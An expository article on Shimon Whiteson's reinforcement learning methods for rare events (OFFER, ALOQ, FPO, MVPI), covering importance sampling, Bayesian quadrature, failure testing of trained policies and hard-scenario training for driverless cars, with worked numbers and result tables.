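# Shimon Whiteson's robust and risk-averse reinforcement learning for rare events

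## Why rare events mislead a learning agent, and which goal to set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most of its methods aim for the highest average reward, and they work poorly when that average depends heavily on a few unlikely events. A robot may finish a hundred ordinary runs for every one in which it hits a wall, yet the collisions may account for most of the reward it loses.

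Between 2016 and 2021, Shimon Whiteson and co-authors published four methods for handling rare events in reinforcement learning and for a related problem, performance that varies too much from run to run. ALOQ appeared as a draft in 2016 and as a conference paper in 2018, OFFER in February 2017, fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO) in 2018 and mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI) in 2021. Whiteson, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford, co-founded Latent Logic and joined the driverless-car company Waymo after it bought the firm in 2019. Whiteson was still at Waymo in December 2025, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136*. An undated event notice, Rora's *Fireside Chat with Shimon Whiteson*, lists the next post as director of research at Google DeepMind.

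The papers have practical motives. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, note that trials on a physical machine are costly and risky, so engineers turn to simulation, where each trial still takes computing time. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, point out that nobody can test a robot's behaviour in every situation, so it is hard to be sure that it works as broadly as intended. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a portfolio manager who wants a good return with less risk, and a warehouse whose robots must perform consistently.

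### A helicopter in the wind

Ciosek and Whiteson use the example of a helicopter that has to learn to hover. At each moment the agent observes the helicopter's state (position, speed, tilt), picks an action and receives a reward or a cost, which is a negative reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π. The policy is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, the parameters φ, determine how likely each action is in each state. One run is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return, R. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps into the episode by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

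Then there is the wind. Outdoors nobody can set it, but in a simulator it is one more input. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call such a condition an environment variable: something the agent cannot observe, which chance settles in the real world and the experimenter can settle in simulation. Write it θ, and write p(θ) for how often each value really occurs. The usual goal is then to find the φ that maximises the expected return,

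J(φ) = E[R(θ, π)], with θ drawn from p(θ).

This is an average over all winds, weighted by how often each occurs. The policy does not take θ as an input, so the same policy has to work in calm air and in a gale. The methods need p(θ), which may come from records or physical trials. Paul and colleagues note in the ALOQ paper that p(θ) can also represent uncertainty about the simulator itself, such as a friction coefficient that no one has measured exactly.

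Simulators have become much richer since these papers appeared. Waymo (2026) describes a controllable driving simulator that can produce a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, using a Google DeepMind model that generates 3D scenes. Someone training a learner in such a simulator must still decide how often it should encounter these events, which is the problem that OFFER, ALOQ and FPO address.

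The standard way to improve φ is a policy gradient method. It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and estimates from them how a small change in φ would change J. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the estimate is

g = average over the batch of (R − b) × ∇ log π(actions taken).

The first factor compares the episode's return with a baseline b, some typical value. The second factor is the direction to move φ to make that episode's actions more likely. The method moves φ a step along g, which makes actions from better-than-typical episodes more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. It then discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

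### One episode in a hundred

Suppose that an episode normally costs 100, but that in one unusual wind, which blows with probability 0.01, the helicopter crashes and the episode costs 100,000. (The proportions are those of a test in the OFFER paper, where a 1-in-100 event multiplies all penalties by a thousand.) The expected cost is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 99 + 1,000 = 1,099,

and 91% of it comes from the one bad wind.

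In a batch of 50 episodes, the chance that the bad wind never blows is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Every episode in such a batch costs 100, so the average is 100, and the data contain no sign that the true average is about eleven times as high. In another 31% of batches the wind blows once and the average is 2,098. In nearly 8% it blows twice and the average is 4,096. No batch of 50 can average close to the true figure of 1,099, because the two closest possible results, 100 and 2,098, both miss it by 999. The estimate is unbiased, since the average over very many batches would be right, but the learner has to act on one batch at a time.

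Larger batches reduce the standard error slowly. Bringing it down to a tenth of the expected cost takes about 8,200 episodes, and the resulting estimate applies only to the current policy, which changes at the next update.

The error matters because it can make the worse policy look better. The policy above flies fast. A more careful policy might have a cost of 150 in ordinary weather and 1,000 in the bad wind. Its expected cost is 158.5, about a seventh of the fast policy's, but in any batch without the bad wind its cost looks 50% higher. So in six updates out of ten, the gradient estimate pushes φ towards the fast flying that leads to crashes.

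In principle, the updates that include a crash have losses large enough to correct the policy on average, but in practice a single crash can produce a step so large that it wrecks what the policy had already learned. Ciosek and Whiteson make the related point that parameters which matter only in the rare event need a different learning rate from the rest. Many modern methods, such as TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), avoid giant steps by capping how far the policy can move in one update. But then a batch with a crash cannot produce a step large enough to outweigh the batches without one.

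Experiments in the ALOQ paper support this pessimistic view. Paul and colleagues tested REINFORCE and TRPO on two simulated robot-arm tasks, one with a small chance that a wall stood near the arm and one in which some joint angles carried a 5% risk of breakage. Each method got 10,000 simulator calls in batches of five, and a batch of five misses a 5% event 77% of the time. Both methods solved the tasks when the wall and the breakages were removed, but with them in place, both quickly settled on an inferior policy and never recovered. In the wall task, TRPO ended with an arm position that had a relatively high chance of a collision. These are small problems with three joints, so they provide little evidence of how often the same thing happens in larger ones, but running the learner for longer did not fix the failure here.

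Whiteson and co-authors call an event of this kind a significant rare event, meaning an unlikely event whose reward or cost is large enough to change which policy has the best expected return. Whether an event qualifies also depends on its probability. If the bad wind blew less often than about once in 2,000 episodes, the fast policy would have the lower expected cost even though a crash would still cost 100,000, and a method that maximises average return would be right to choose it. Someone who estimated the probability at 1 in 2,500 when it was really 1 in 100 would therefore pick the wrong policy even with a perfect learning algorithm. A large, rare reward distorts learning in the same way, because a learner that never encounters it has no reason to pursue it.

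### Four goals that disagree

All of this assumes that the goal is to optimize the average. A practitioner has to choose the goal first, and there are at least three serious alternatives.

Maximising expected return is risk-neutral, so a loss of 2,000 with probability 0.01 counts as much as a certain loss of 20. A risk-averse practitioner accepts a somewhat worse average in exchange for less spread or fewer bad outcomes. One way to do this is to subtract λ times the variance from the expected return, where λ sets how much average return to give up for lower variance. Another is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. The most cautious goal is to maximise performance in the worst condition the policy could face.

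These goals can rank the same two policies differently. Suppose a fast policy costs 100 in 99% of episodes and 2,000 in the other 1%, while a steady policy costs 100 in 95% of episodes and 600 in the other 5%.

| Goal (lower is better) | Fast | Steady | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 119 | 125 | Fast |
| Expected cost + 0.001 × variance | 154.7 | 136.9 | Steady |
| CVaR, worst 5% of episodes | 480 | 600 | Fast |
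| Worst case | 2,000 | 600 | Steady |

The CVaR row may look odd because it favors the fast policy, even though CVaR is meant for people who worry about disasters. The worst 5% of the fast policy's episodes consist of the 1% that cost 2,000 and another 4% that cost 100, for an average of 480. The ranking flips when the fraction falls below about 3.8%, and for the worst 1% the fast policy averages 2,000 against the other policy's 600. A goal of protecting the tail therefore has to specify what fraction of episodes counts as the tail.

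The right goal depends on who bears the losses and how often the policy will run. An operator who will make a million flights and can afford each loss will pay very close to the average cost, so the fast policy saves about six million. This argument for the fast policy fails if the operator has only one helicopter, or if a crash would kill someone who doesn't benefit from the savings.

Variance has a well-developed theory, and Zhang and colleagues choose it because it is easy to interpret and compute with. But it penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes as much as unexpectedly bad ones. A policy that always costs 110 is worse in every episode than one that costs either 20 or 100 with equal probability. Yet the constant policy has no variance, so any λ above about 0.031 makes it the preferred choice. This case is extreme, but it is a reason to choose λ carefully and to check what the resulting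 policy does.

CVaR does not have this defect, because it ignores the good outcomes. But it needs data from the tail, which a small batch lacks. EPOpt, a method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, draws a set of simulator conditions at random, runs episodes in them and updates the policy using only the worst fraction of the batch. In the FPO paper, Paul and colleagues object that this throws away most of the data, and that EPOpt still draws its conditions from p(θ), so rare events seldom turn up. This happens in the 1-in-100 example, where the worst tenth of a 50-episode batch is five episodes, and 60% of the time all five are ordinary ones that cost 100. A cautious goal alone does not fix the sampling problem.

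Preparing for the worst case has the advantage of not requiring p(θ). The designer can account for a dangerous wind without knowing how often it occurs. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, by Pinto and colleagues, takes a similar approach, training the agent against an adversary that learns to apply destabilising forces. But someone has to decide how strong the adversary may be. If any wind is allowed, the best helicopter policy may be to stay on the ground. Paul and colleagues raise a similar objection, that the designer needs considerable prior knowledge to make the task hard enough to teach the agent something but easy enough to learn.

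OFFER, ALOQ and FPO all belong in the first row of the table. They change which winds the simulator produces during training so that the learner encounters the important ones often enough, but they still evaluate a policy by its average under p(θ). Ciosek and Whiteson explicitly contrast their risk-neutral objective with the risk-averse ones common in research on safe reinforcement learning. In the titles of the ALOQ and FPO papers, "robust" means that rare events do not stop the learner from finding the policy with the best average, not that the policy guards against the worst. Given the two policies in the table, each of these methods, working perfectly, would choose the fast one despite its loss of 2,000 in one flight out of a hundred.

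Methods that optimise the average can still prevent many disasters when each disaster has a high enough cost. In another robot-arm test, Paul and colleagues compared ALOQ's policy with one tuned to the single most probable value of the joint friction. ALOQ's policy had fewer episodes with very low costs, but its average cost was 31% lower, and costs of 70 or more occurred in 0.2% of its episodes, compared with 4.2% for the other policy. This safety was a by-product of lowering the average cost, so the same method might well have accepted more broken joints if each had added much less to the cost.

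MVPI is the risk-averse method in the group. It accepts a lower average return in exchange for less variance, but it penalises the variance of the reward at a random time step, whereas the table uses the variance of the whole episode's return. It also does nothing to make rare events more frequent in training, so if the bad wind never occurs in the data, the measured variance will be too low and the measured average return too high.

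## Showing the learner rare events more often: OFFER and failure testing

In the helicopter example, the bad wind blows in one episode out of a hundred and accounts for 91% of the expected cost. A simulator can produce this wind as often as the experimenter likes, but a learner that trains mostly in it will give it too much weight unless the experimenter corrects the average, usually with importance sampling.

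### Importance sampling

The experimenter draws conditions from a proposal distribution q(θ) instead of the true distribution p(θ), then multiplies each result by p(θ)/q(θ). This weight corrects for conditions being more or less common under q than under p.

Suppose the simulator produces the bad wind with probability 0.8. A crash then has a weight of 0.01/0.8 = 0.0125, so its cost of 100,000 counts as 1,250. An ordinary episode has a weight of 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, so its cost of 100 counts as 495. The mean is

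0.8 × 1,250 + 0.2 × 495 = 1,099,

the same as before. But the standard deviation of one sample falls from about 9,940 to 302, because the two possible values now lie 755 apart instead of 99,900. Bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the expected cost takes 8 episodes instead of about 8,200.

The size of the gain depends on q:

| Probability of the bad wind in the simulator | Standard deviation of one weighted sample |
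|---|---|
| 0.01 (the true value) | 9,940 |
| 0.5 | 901 |
| 0.8 | 302 |
| 0.91 | 0.3 |
| 0.999 | 3,097 |

The noise almost vanishes at q = 0.91 because that is the bad wind's share of the expected cost. Anyone who knew this share would already know the expected cost, so in practice q has to be guessed or learned. Raising q too far, to 0.999, brings back about a third of the original noise because ordinary episodes become very scarce and have large weights.

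### From a known rare event to an unknown one

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) built this correction into a learning algorithm. Their examples of rare events include broken links in a computer network and a gust that rolls a robot over. The experimenter must specify the rare states and their true probability, and must be able to control how often they occur in the simulator. The algorithm needs no other knowledge of how the simulator works, because every other probability is the same under p and q and cancels out of the weight. It starts by making the rare event happen half the time, then moves that rate towards the event's share of the total value, as in the 91% case above. It evaluates a fixed policy but does not search for a better one.

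OFFER (off-environment reinforcement learning) tries to work without that prior knowledge and while the policy is still changing. In Ciosek and Whiteson's example, an engineer may know that a tornado destabilises a helicopter but not know whether this matters for choosing between policies, which simulator settings produce a tornado, or how often the learner should face one.

OFFER reduces the variance of the policy gradient, whereas the calculation above reduces the variance of the cost. A storm that destroys the helicopter whatever the policy does adds a lot to the expected cost, but if the baseline accounts for the storm, it gives no information about which way to move φ. Simulating the storm often would therefore do little to reduce the gradient's variance.

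Each pass through OFFER's loop has four steps:

1. The simulator runs one episode with the current policy, drawing the environment's random behaviour from q.
2. OFFER computes the weight w, which is the probability of the environment's behaviour in that episode under p divided by its probability under q.
3. It estimates the policy gradient from the episode, multiplies it by w and moves φ.
4. It adjusts ψ, the parameters of q, so that future gradient estimates will vary less.

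The weighted gradient in step 3 is

g = w × Σ γ^t u_t ∇ log π(action at time t),

where u_t measures how much better or worse things went after that action than the baseline predicted. OFFER then changes each parameter φ_i by α g_i / H_i. Here α is a general step size and H_i is a running average of the estimated curvature in that parameter, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. The H_i are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. OFFER ignores the other entries, which keeps the computation about as cheap as an ordinary gradient step.

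Rare events make these separate step sizes necessary. Suppose that one parameter matters only for recovering from the bad wind, where costs are 1,000 times larger than usual. Its gradients will also be about 1,000 times larger, so a common step size would either barely move the other parameters or move this one much too far. The curvature also grows with the costs, so the factor of 1,000 cancels in g_i / H_i.

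Step 4 minimises the trace of the gradient's covariance matrix, which is simply the sum of the variances of the components of g. The formula for this step in the OFFER paper reduces to moving ψ, on average, along

|g|² × ∇ log q(episode).

This has the same form as REINFORCE, with the squared length of the gradient in place of the reward. Conditions that produce long weighted gradients become more common. As they do, their weights shrink, and the process settles when the two effects balance.

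Ciosek and Whiteson argue that a steadier gradient also means steadier parameter updates, but the trace adds up the variances before the division by H_i, so the parameters with the largest raw gradients dominate it. If the policy had separate parameters for ordinary and rare episodes, minimising the variance of the actual updates would bring the split between the two closer to even. This difference may be harmless, since the parameters with the largest gradients also tend to matter most for the expected return.

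Ciosek and Whiteson prove that φ converges to a local optimum and ψ to a local minimum of the gradient variance, given nine assumptions. Some are routine, such as that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that q gives every possible episode some probability. Others are demanding. The objective must be convex in a region around the optimum and φ must never leave that region, so the learner in effect starts near the optimum. The spread of the gradient estimates must also stay within certain bounds, and large importance weights can push it outside them. *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, a 2016 workshop version, calls the conditions "mild", which seems generous if the policy is a neural network. The proof covers any q that meets the assumptions, so it shows that a poor q slows learning without preventing it, but not that OFFER's own q speeds learning up.

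### Mountain car and a robot arm

The evidence for OFFER's speed comes from four experiments, each averaged over 48 runs. Three use mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In Ciosek and Whiteson's version, 1% of episodes are rare events in which the landscape is shifted to the right, so the car has to change direction at different points, and every penalty is 1,000 times larger.

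In the first experiment, the policy could detect whether an episode was ordinary or contained the rare event, and it had separate parameters for each. The standard policy gradient method learned to drive in ordinary episodes but barely improved the average penalty, because those episodes contribute little to it. OFFER raised the probability of the rare event to about 0.8 and learned to handle it, but learned more slowly in ordinary episodes. In the second experiment, the policy could not detect the difference and used the same parameters for both. OFFER settled on a probability of about 0.9. Because the two situations are similar, what it learned in one carried over to the other, and it soon caught up with the standard method even on ordinary episodes.

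These probabilities are close to the theoretical optimum. The gradient variance is lowest when q samples each kind of episode in proportion to its true probability times its typical gradient size. If rare episodes have gradients 1,000 times larger, the best probability of sampling one is 10/(10 + 0.99), or about 0.91.

The first two experiments had only one setting to learn, the probability of the rare event, so they hardly test whether OFFER can discover what the rare event is. The third experiment tests this with four settings. Two were triggers that both had to occur to produce the rare event, and the other two made the car's surroundings slippery or its movement jittery. OFFER raised both trigger settings and left the other two at values that varied from run to run. The fourth experiment used the simulated arm from the ALOQ paper, which occasionally has a wall nearby. OFFER learned to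 avoid the wall, while the baseline never solved the task.

The only baseline in these experiments was the same policy update without a learned q. This comparison isolates the effect of changing q, but it omits an obvious, simple alternative, which is to fix the probability of the rare event at one half. In the helicopter calculation, doing so cuts the standard deviation from 9,940 to 901. Even with the four settings, fixing both triggers at one half would produce the rare event in a quarter of episodes if the triggers are independent. The experiments are therefore good evidence for showing the learner more rare events, but much weaker evidence that it is worth learning exactly how many to show.

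### When the weights become unstable

OFFER has to know the probability of every transition the simulator makes, under both p and q. The full weight is

w = p(first state)/q(first state) × the product over all steps of p(next state)/q(next state),

where each next-state probability depends on the current state and action. If chance settles the wind before take-off and q changes nothing else, every factor after the first is 1 and the weight is harmless. But many simulators produce a next state without giving its probability, and then nobody can compute the weight at all. Paul and colleagues raise this objection in the FPO paper, and add that the weights can become unstable when the environment variable affects anything beyond the initial state.

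Multiplying the ratios p/q across time steps causes the instability. Suppose a gust has a 1% chance of striking at each step and q raises this to about 11%. The ratio at one step still averages 1, and its average square, the second moment, is only about 1.1. But after 100 independent steps, the second moment of the whole weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The weight still averages 1, but its standard deviation is about 117. A typical episode has a weight below one ten-millionth, and a few episodes with enormous weights make up almost the whole average. OFFER's fourth step would tend to push q back towards p to avoid this, giving up the extra gusts. That step also has trouble adjusting q in the right direction, because its own estimate squares the weighted gradient and is therefore even noisier.

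Paul and colleagues' more basic objection is that the q with the steadiest gradient may not improve the policy fastest. In their own tests, OFFER ended up ignoring an event that occurred in 2% of episodes.

Another limit of OFFER is that it can only raise the frequency of an event after sampling it, because until then no gradient points in that direction. An event that occurs 1 time in 100 is sampled early, but the failures that remain in a well-trained policy may be so rare that training ends before OFFER samples one.

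### Searching for failures in a finished policy

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how long it can take to see a rare failure. They looked for starting conditions that made trained policies fail. The tasks were driving around simulated race tracks without hitting a wall and keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet. The typical humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who sampled at random would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, which is more than it took to train the policy.

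Their solution was to learn from weaker versions of the same policy. The humanoid falls more often during training than at the end, so the training episodes contain many more failures. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when it fell very often, and trained a neural network on the last 200,000 episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting pose. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 random poses, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. This took a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. On the driving task, where they drew 1,000 tracks at a time, it took 5 episodes, about 198 times fewer.

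Because finding a failure does not give its probability, Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate with importance sampling. They drew each starting condition in proportion to its original probability times the square root of its predicted failure probability, then weighted the results to correct for the changed sampling. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of about 510,000. The weights stay manageable because only the distribution of starting conditions changes, so each episode needs one probability ratio rather than a product of ratios over time.

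This also made it possible to choose between policies. Of 50 versions saved during training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so those tests could not rank those 36. The last version was not necessarily the safest, because reliability did not rise steadily during training.

The method assumes that weak policies fail in ways related to how the final policy fails. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new kind, the predictor will direct testing to the wrong situations, and the estimated risk may be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They cite work by Frank and colleagues as one of the few earlier attempts to deal with rare failures in reinforcement learning, and do not mention OFFER.

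The same year, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied adaptive importance sampling to driverless cars. They simulated a two-kilometre stretch of highway with six vehicles, and learned p from recordings of real traffic, including a range of human driving styles. They measured how close in time the car came to a collision, so near misses could guide the search, which would not be possible with a yes-or-no failure signal. They ran a batch of simulations, moved q towards the most dangerous 1% and repeated. In the resulting simulations, other cars boxed the test car in, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

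The learned q produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, but the gain in accuracy was smaller. After 100,000 simulations with each method, the standard error for the rarest event was about 9 per million for the learned q and 14 per million for random sampling. For a milder event, which happened about once in 540 simulations, the two methods were equally accurate. O'Kelly and colleagues varied about 500 quantities at once, and the ratios multiply across quantities much as OFFER's multiply across time steps. The researchers had to keep q close to p to prevent numerical problems, which limits how much any such method can gain.

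### Hard scenarios at Waymo

Whiteson's later work at Waymo deals with recorded traffic, most of which is uneventful. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), by Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues including Whiteson, Paul, O'Kelly and Sinha, reports that only Waymo's own car was moving in about half of a random sample. The team trained a model to predict which ten-second recordings would lead to a collision or near miss when Waymo's experimental planners drove them in simulation. They then trained a new driving policy, by imitation, with more of the difficult recordings. It had 15% fewer collisions than a policy trained on all the data, while using a tenth as much.

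Unlike OFFER, this approach does not reweight the examples to match their true frequencies. The policy therefore trains for harder conditions than it will drive in, and the training can be made too hard.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study that Whiteson co-authored, compares a policy that learned by imitation alone with BC-SAC, which also used reinforcement learning with penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. It reports that BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenarios. Both policies trained on the same hardest 10% of recordings, so the choice of training data does not explain the improvement.

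| Policy and training data | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| BC-SAC, hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| BC-SAC, all recordings | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |

The last two rows show that the hard data itself reduced failures on the hardest tests by 30%. Across all tests, BC-SAC failed at least as often as imitation and covered less ground. Training on only the hardest 1% gave worse results than training on the hardest 10%. These results are averages of three training runs in a simulator where the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and cannot react. In a sample of 40 BC-SAC failures, 15 happened because the car had departed from the recording and another vehicle drove into it, so the simulator probably overstates BC-SAC's failure rate.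 Lu and colleagues cite Frank and colleagues, ALOQ and FPO on the importance of training data when rare cases matter, but not OFFER.

Recordings can only supply events that have happened to somebody's car. Waymo's 2026 simulator removes this limit by letting engineers describe a scene in words, rearrange the road layout or change what the car did in a real drive. Waymo published no failure rates with it. Simulating a tornado can test whether the car copes with one, but it doesn't provide p, the probability of encountering one. Estimating risk on the road would require getting that probability from another source.

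### The case for sheer volume

A rival approach is to simulate so much driving that rare situations arise on their own. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic, in which copies of the policy controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. They used no human driving data and scripted no dangerous scenarios. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, and in the team's own simulator it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

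This seriously challenges the idea that a learner needs someone, or some algorithm, to pick out the rare events. But the training was not a plain sample of ordinary traffic. The team randomised how much each road user cared about safety and rules, so some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. They also discarded up to 80% of the samples, where the action had turned out about as well as expected, because these contributed almost nothing to learning. Training therefore still concentrated on unusual moments, selected after the simulation instead of before it.

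The 17.5-year figure comes from a setting where every road user put safety first. The whole study was also simulated, with little modelling of cameras and other sensors, so the figure can't be compared directly with human crash rates. The team hasn't tested self-play against OFFER or any similar method.

Differences in the cost of an episode explain much of the disagreement. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues paid less than $5 per million kilometres. At that rate, the three million kilometres to the next incident cost about $15, and random testing is good enough. Simulating what a camera sees is slower, by a factor of about 15 in the tests by O'Kelly and colleagues, and trials on a physical robot are slower still. Choosing episodes carefully is more worthwhile when each one is slow or expensive to run.

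## Choosing each simulation with a statistical model: ALOQ and fingerprint policy optimisation

OFFER makes one small change to the policy after each episode and then discards the episode, which is wasteful when episodes are slow or expensive. ALOQ (alternating optimisation and quadrature) keeps every result, fits a statistical model to all of them, and uses the model to choose the next policy to try and the conditions to try it in.

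### Predicting returns without simulating them

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the value of an unknown function at any input and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar values. A common formula for the correlation between the values at x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(distance between x and x′ / ℓ)²),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still tell us about each other. Suppose the model starts by predicting 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10, and a first trial gives a value of 10. Half a lengthscale away, the prediction becomes 7.8 with a standard deviation of 6.3. Two lengthscales away, it has hardly moved from 0, and the standard deviation is still about 10.

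Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to search for the best input to a function that is slow to evaluate. After each trial it updates the model, scores the candidate inputs and tries the one with the highest score. ALOQ's score is the predicted value plus κ standard deviations. With κ = 1.5, a candidate predicted at 50 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 53, while one predicted at 40 with a standard deviation of 10 scores 55. ALOQ tries the second candidate because it could be much better than predicted.

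Bayesian quadrature estimates the helicopter's average return by weighting the model's predicted return in each wind by p(θ). *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that averaging a Gaussian process over θ produces another Gaussian process, so the average has its own standard deviation and Bayesian optimisation can work on it directly. For a given model, this standard deviation depends on which conditions the experimenter has simulated but not on the returns, so ALOQ can calculate how much an episode would reduce the uncertainty before running it.

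This calculation leads ALOQ to simulate rare events. Suppose the model treats the returns in the helicopter's two winds as unrelated and equally uncertain, each with variance s². The variance of their weighted average is 0.99²s² + 0.01²s². The ordinary wind accounts for 99.99% of this, so ALOQ simulates it first. If flights in the same wind always gave the same return, a second ordinary flight would add nothing, so ALOQ would pick the bad wind next. Random sampling would take 100 flights on average to reach it. The advantage shrinks if returns vary by chance within each wind. With a standard deviation of s/10, ALOQ makes about ten ordinary flights before trying the bad wind.

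### One round of ALOQ

Paul and colleagues model the return as a function of both φ and θ. Each round has six steps:

1. ALOQ updates the Gaussian process with all the results so far.
2. For each candidate φ, it averages the model's predictions over p(θ), which gives a mean and a standard deviation for J(φ). This takes many predictions but no simulation.
3. It picks the φ with the highest mean plus κ standard deviations.
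4. For that φ, it picks the θ that would most reduce the uncertainty about J(φ).
5. It simulates one episode with this φ and θ and records the return.
6. It takes the policy with the best predicted average among those already tried, picks a θ for it in the same way as in step 4, and simulates that policy again.

The last step guards against choosing a policy only because the model has overestimated it. When many policies are compared, the highest estimate is often too high, and another episode may reveal the error.

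The correlation formula also wrongly assumes that returns change at about the same rate everywhere. Moving a distant wall slightly closer to a robot arm makes no difference, but the same movement near the arm can cause a collision. ALOQ therefore warps each input before fitting the model, stretching the regions where returns change quickly and squeezing the others. The warping curve has two parameters, which ALOQ learns from the data. The technique comes from *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-stationary Functions* (Snoek, Swersky and colleagues, 2014). Warping treats each input separately, so it can only partly correct for a collision boundary that depends on a combination of joint angles.

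### Robot arms, damaged legs and test functions

In the two robot-arm tasks, the policy is a set of three joint angles, and an episode without an accident costs 100 times the distance between the arm's tip and its target. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the ALOQ paper, sets the cost of a collision at 2,500 and of a broken joint at 2,000. The table gives the median expected cost of the final policy over 20 runs, with the range of the middle half of the runs in brackets. The naive method applies Bayesian optimisation to the policy alone, drawing θ from p(θ) and treating its effects as noise.

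| Method | Collision avoidance | Joint breakage |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 (7.6–22.3) | 7.7 (4.6–16.7) |
| Naive method | 40.0 (26.7–42.1) | 100.6 (13.2–106.7) |
| TRPO | 28.3 (27.8–28.6) | 148.0 (146.0–150.0) |
| ALOQ with random θ | 16.4 (12.8–25.1) | 15.4 (6.6–102.7) |
| ALOQ without warping | 17.3 (13.6–21.0) | 18.9 (5.8–34.0) |
| ALOQ without re-testing | 74.1 (13.7–221.9) | 17.1 (8.0–110.0) |

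A 5% risk of breakage adds 100 to the expected cost, so the naive method's median of 100.6 is what an arm would score if it reached the target almost exactly with a 5% risk of breaking. ALOQ's median of 7.7 is possible only if the arm avoids the risky angles and stops a little short of the target. In the collision task, each of the ten wall positions nearest the arm had a probability of 0.75%, so hitting the wall in one of them adds about 19 to the expected cost, which is roughly the gap between ALOQ and TRPO.

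ALOQ needed fewer than 200 simulator calls per run. The bottom three rows show that each of its components improved the median result, though the ranges overlap a good deal. Re-testing mattered most in the collision task. Drawing θ at random still gave a decent median in the breakage task, but at least a quarter of those runs ended with a cost above 100.

The friction test, in which ALOQ's policy avoided most of the episodes with very high costs, also required the researchers to estimate p(θ). They ran a baseline policy, inferred from its returns which friction values were plausible, and gave ALOQ 50 of these values. ALOQ's average cost was 19.82, against 28.76 for the policy tuned to the likeliest value. A version of ALOQ that drew θ at random averaged 25.95, and 5.5% of its episodes cost 70 or more. The researchers tested all the policies on friction values drawn from the same estimated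 distribution, so the result shows that planning for known uncertainty about friction helps, but not how well the policies perform when the estimate is wrong.

The next test used a six-legged robot that had to cross a finish line. Each of its front and back legs had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing, which gives 81 combinations. ALOQ searched an existing archive of 12,514 gaits for the one with the best average. When the robot was damaged, this gait had an expected return of 77.7, compared with 65.5 for the gait that was best for an undamaged robot. The experiment is a good test of robustness but not of rare events, since the robot is damaged 48% of the time.

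Paul and colleagues then tried ALOQ's gait on a physical robot, with damage limited to the back legs. That gait did better than the one chosen for an undamaged robot, but both did worse than in simulation. Without damage, both gaits covered more than a metre in simulation and at most 0.75 metres in reality.

ALOQ's extra components matter less when there are no rare events. On Branin, a standard test function where lower is better, ALOQ's median was 330, against 326 without re-testing, 328 without warping and 646 for the naive method, so modelling θ helped a lot but re-testing and warping did not. On Hartmann 6, where higher is better, ALOQ scored 0.94 and the naive method 0.82, but an older method by Williams, Santner and Notz scored 1.10. The ranking changed on two functions that Paul and colleagues designed to contain rare events. On one, ALOQ scored 0.64, while the naive and older methods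 both scored 0.08.

### What limits ALOQ

ALOQ searches directly over φ, which works only if the policy has few parameters. In a later test with 47 parameters, its median return was 57, compared with 442 for FPO. Bayesian optimisation has improved since then. In a space with many dimensions, almost all points are far apart, so an ordinary Gaussian process treats them as unrelated. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) largely fixed this by making the expected lengthscales grow with the number of dimensions. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions using a simpler, linear model. So having 47 parameters no longer rules out Bayesian optimisation by itself. But both papers optimised functions with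 no θ to average over, and both rely on very smooth models, whereas a crash makes the return change abruptly.

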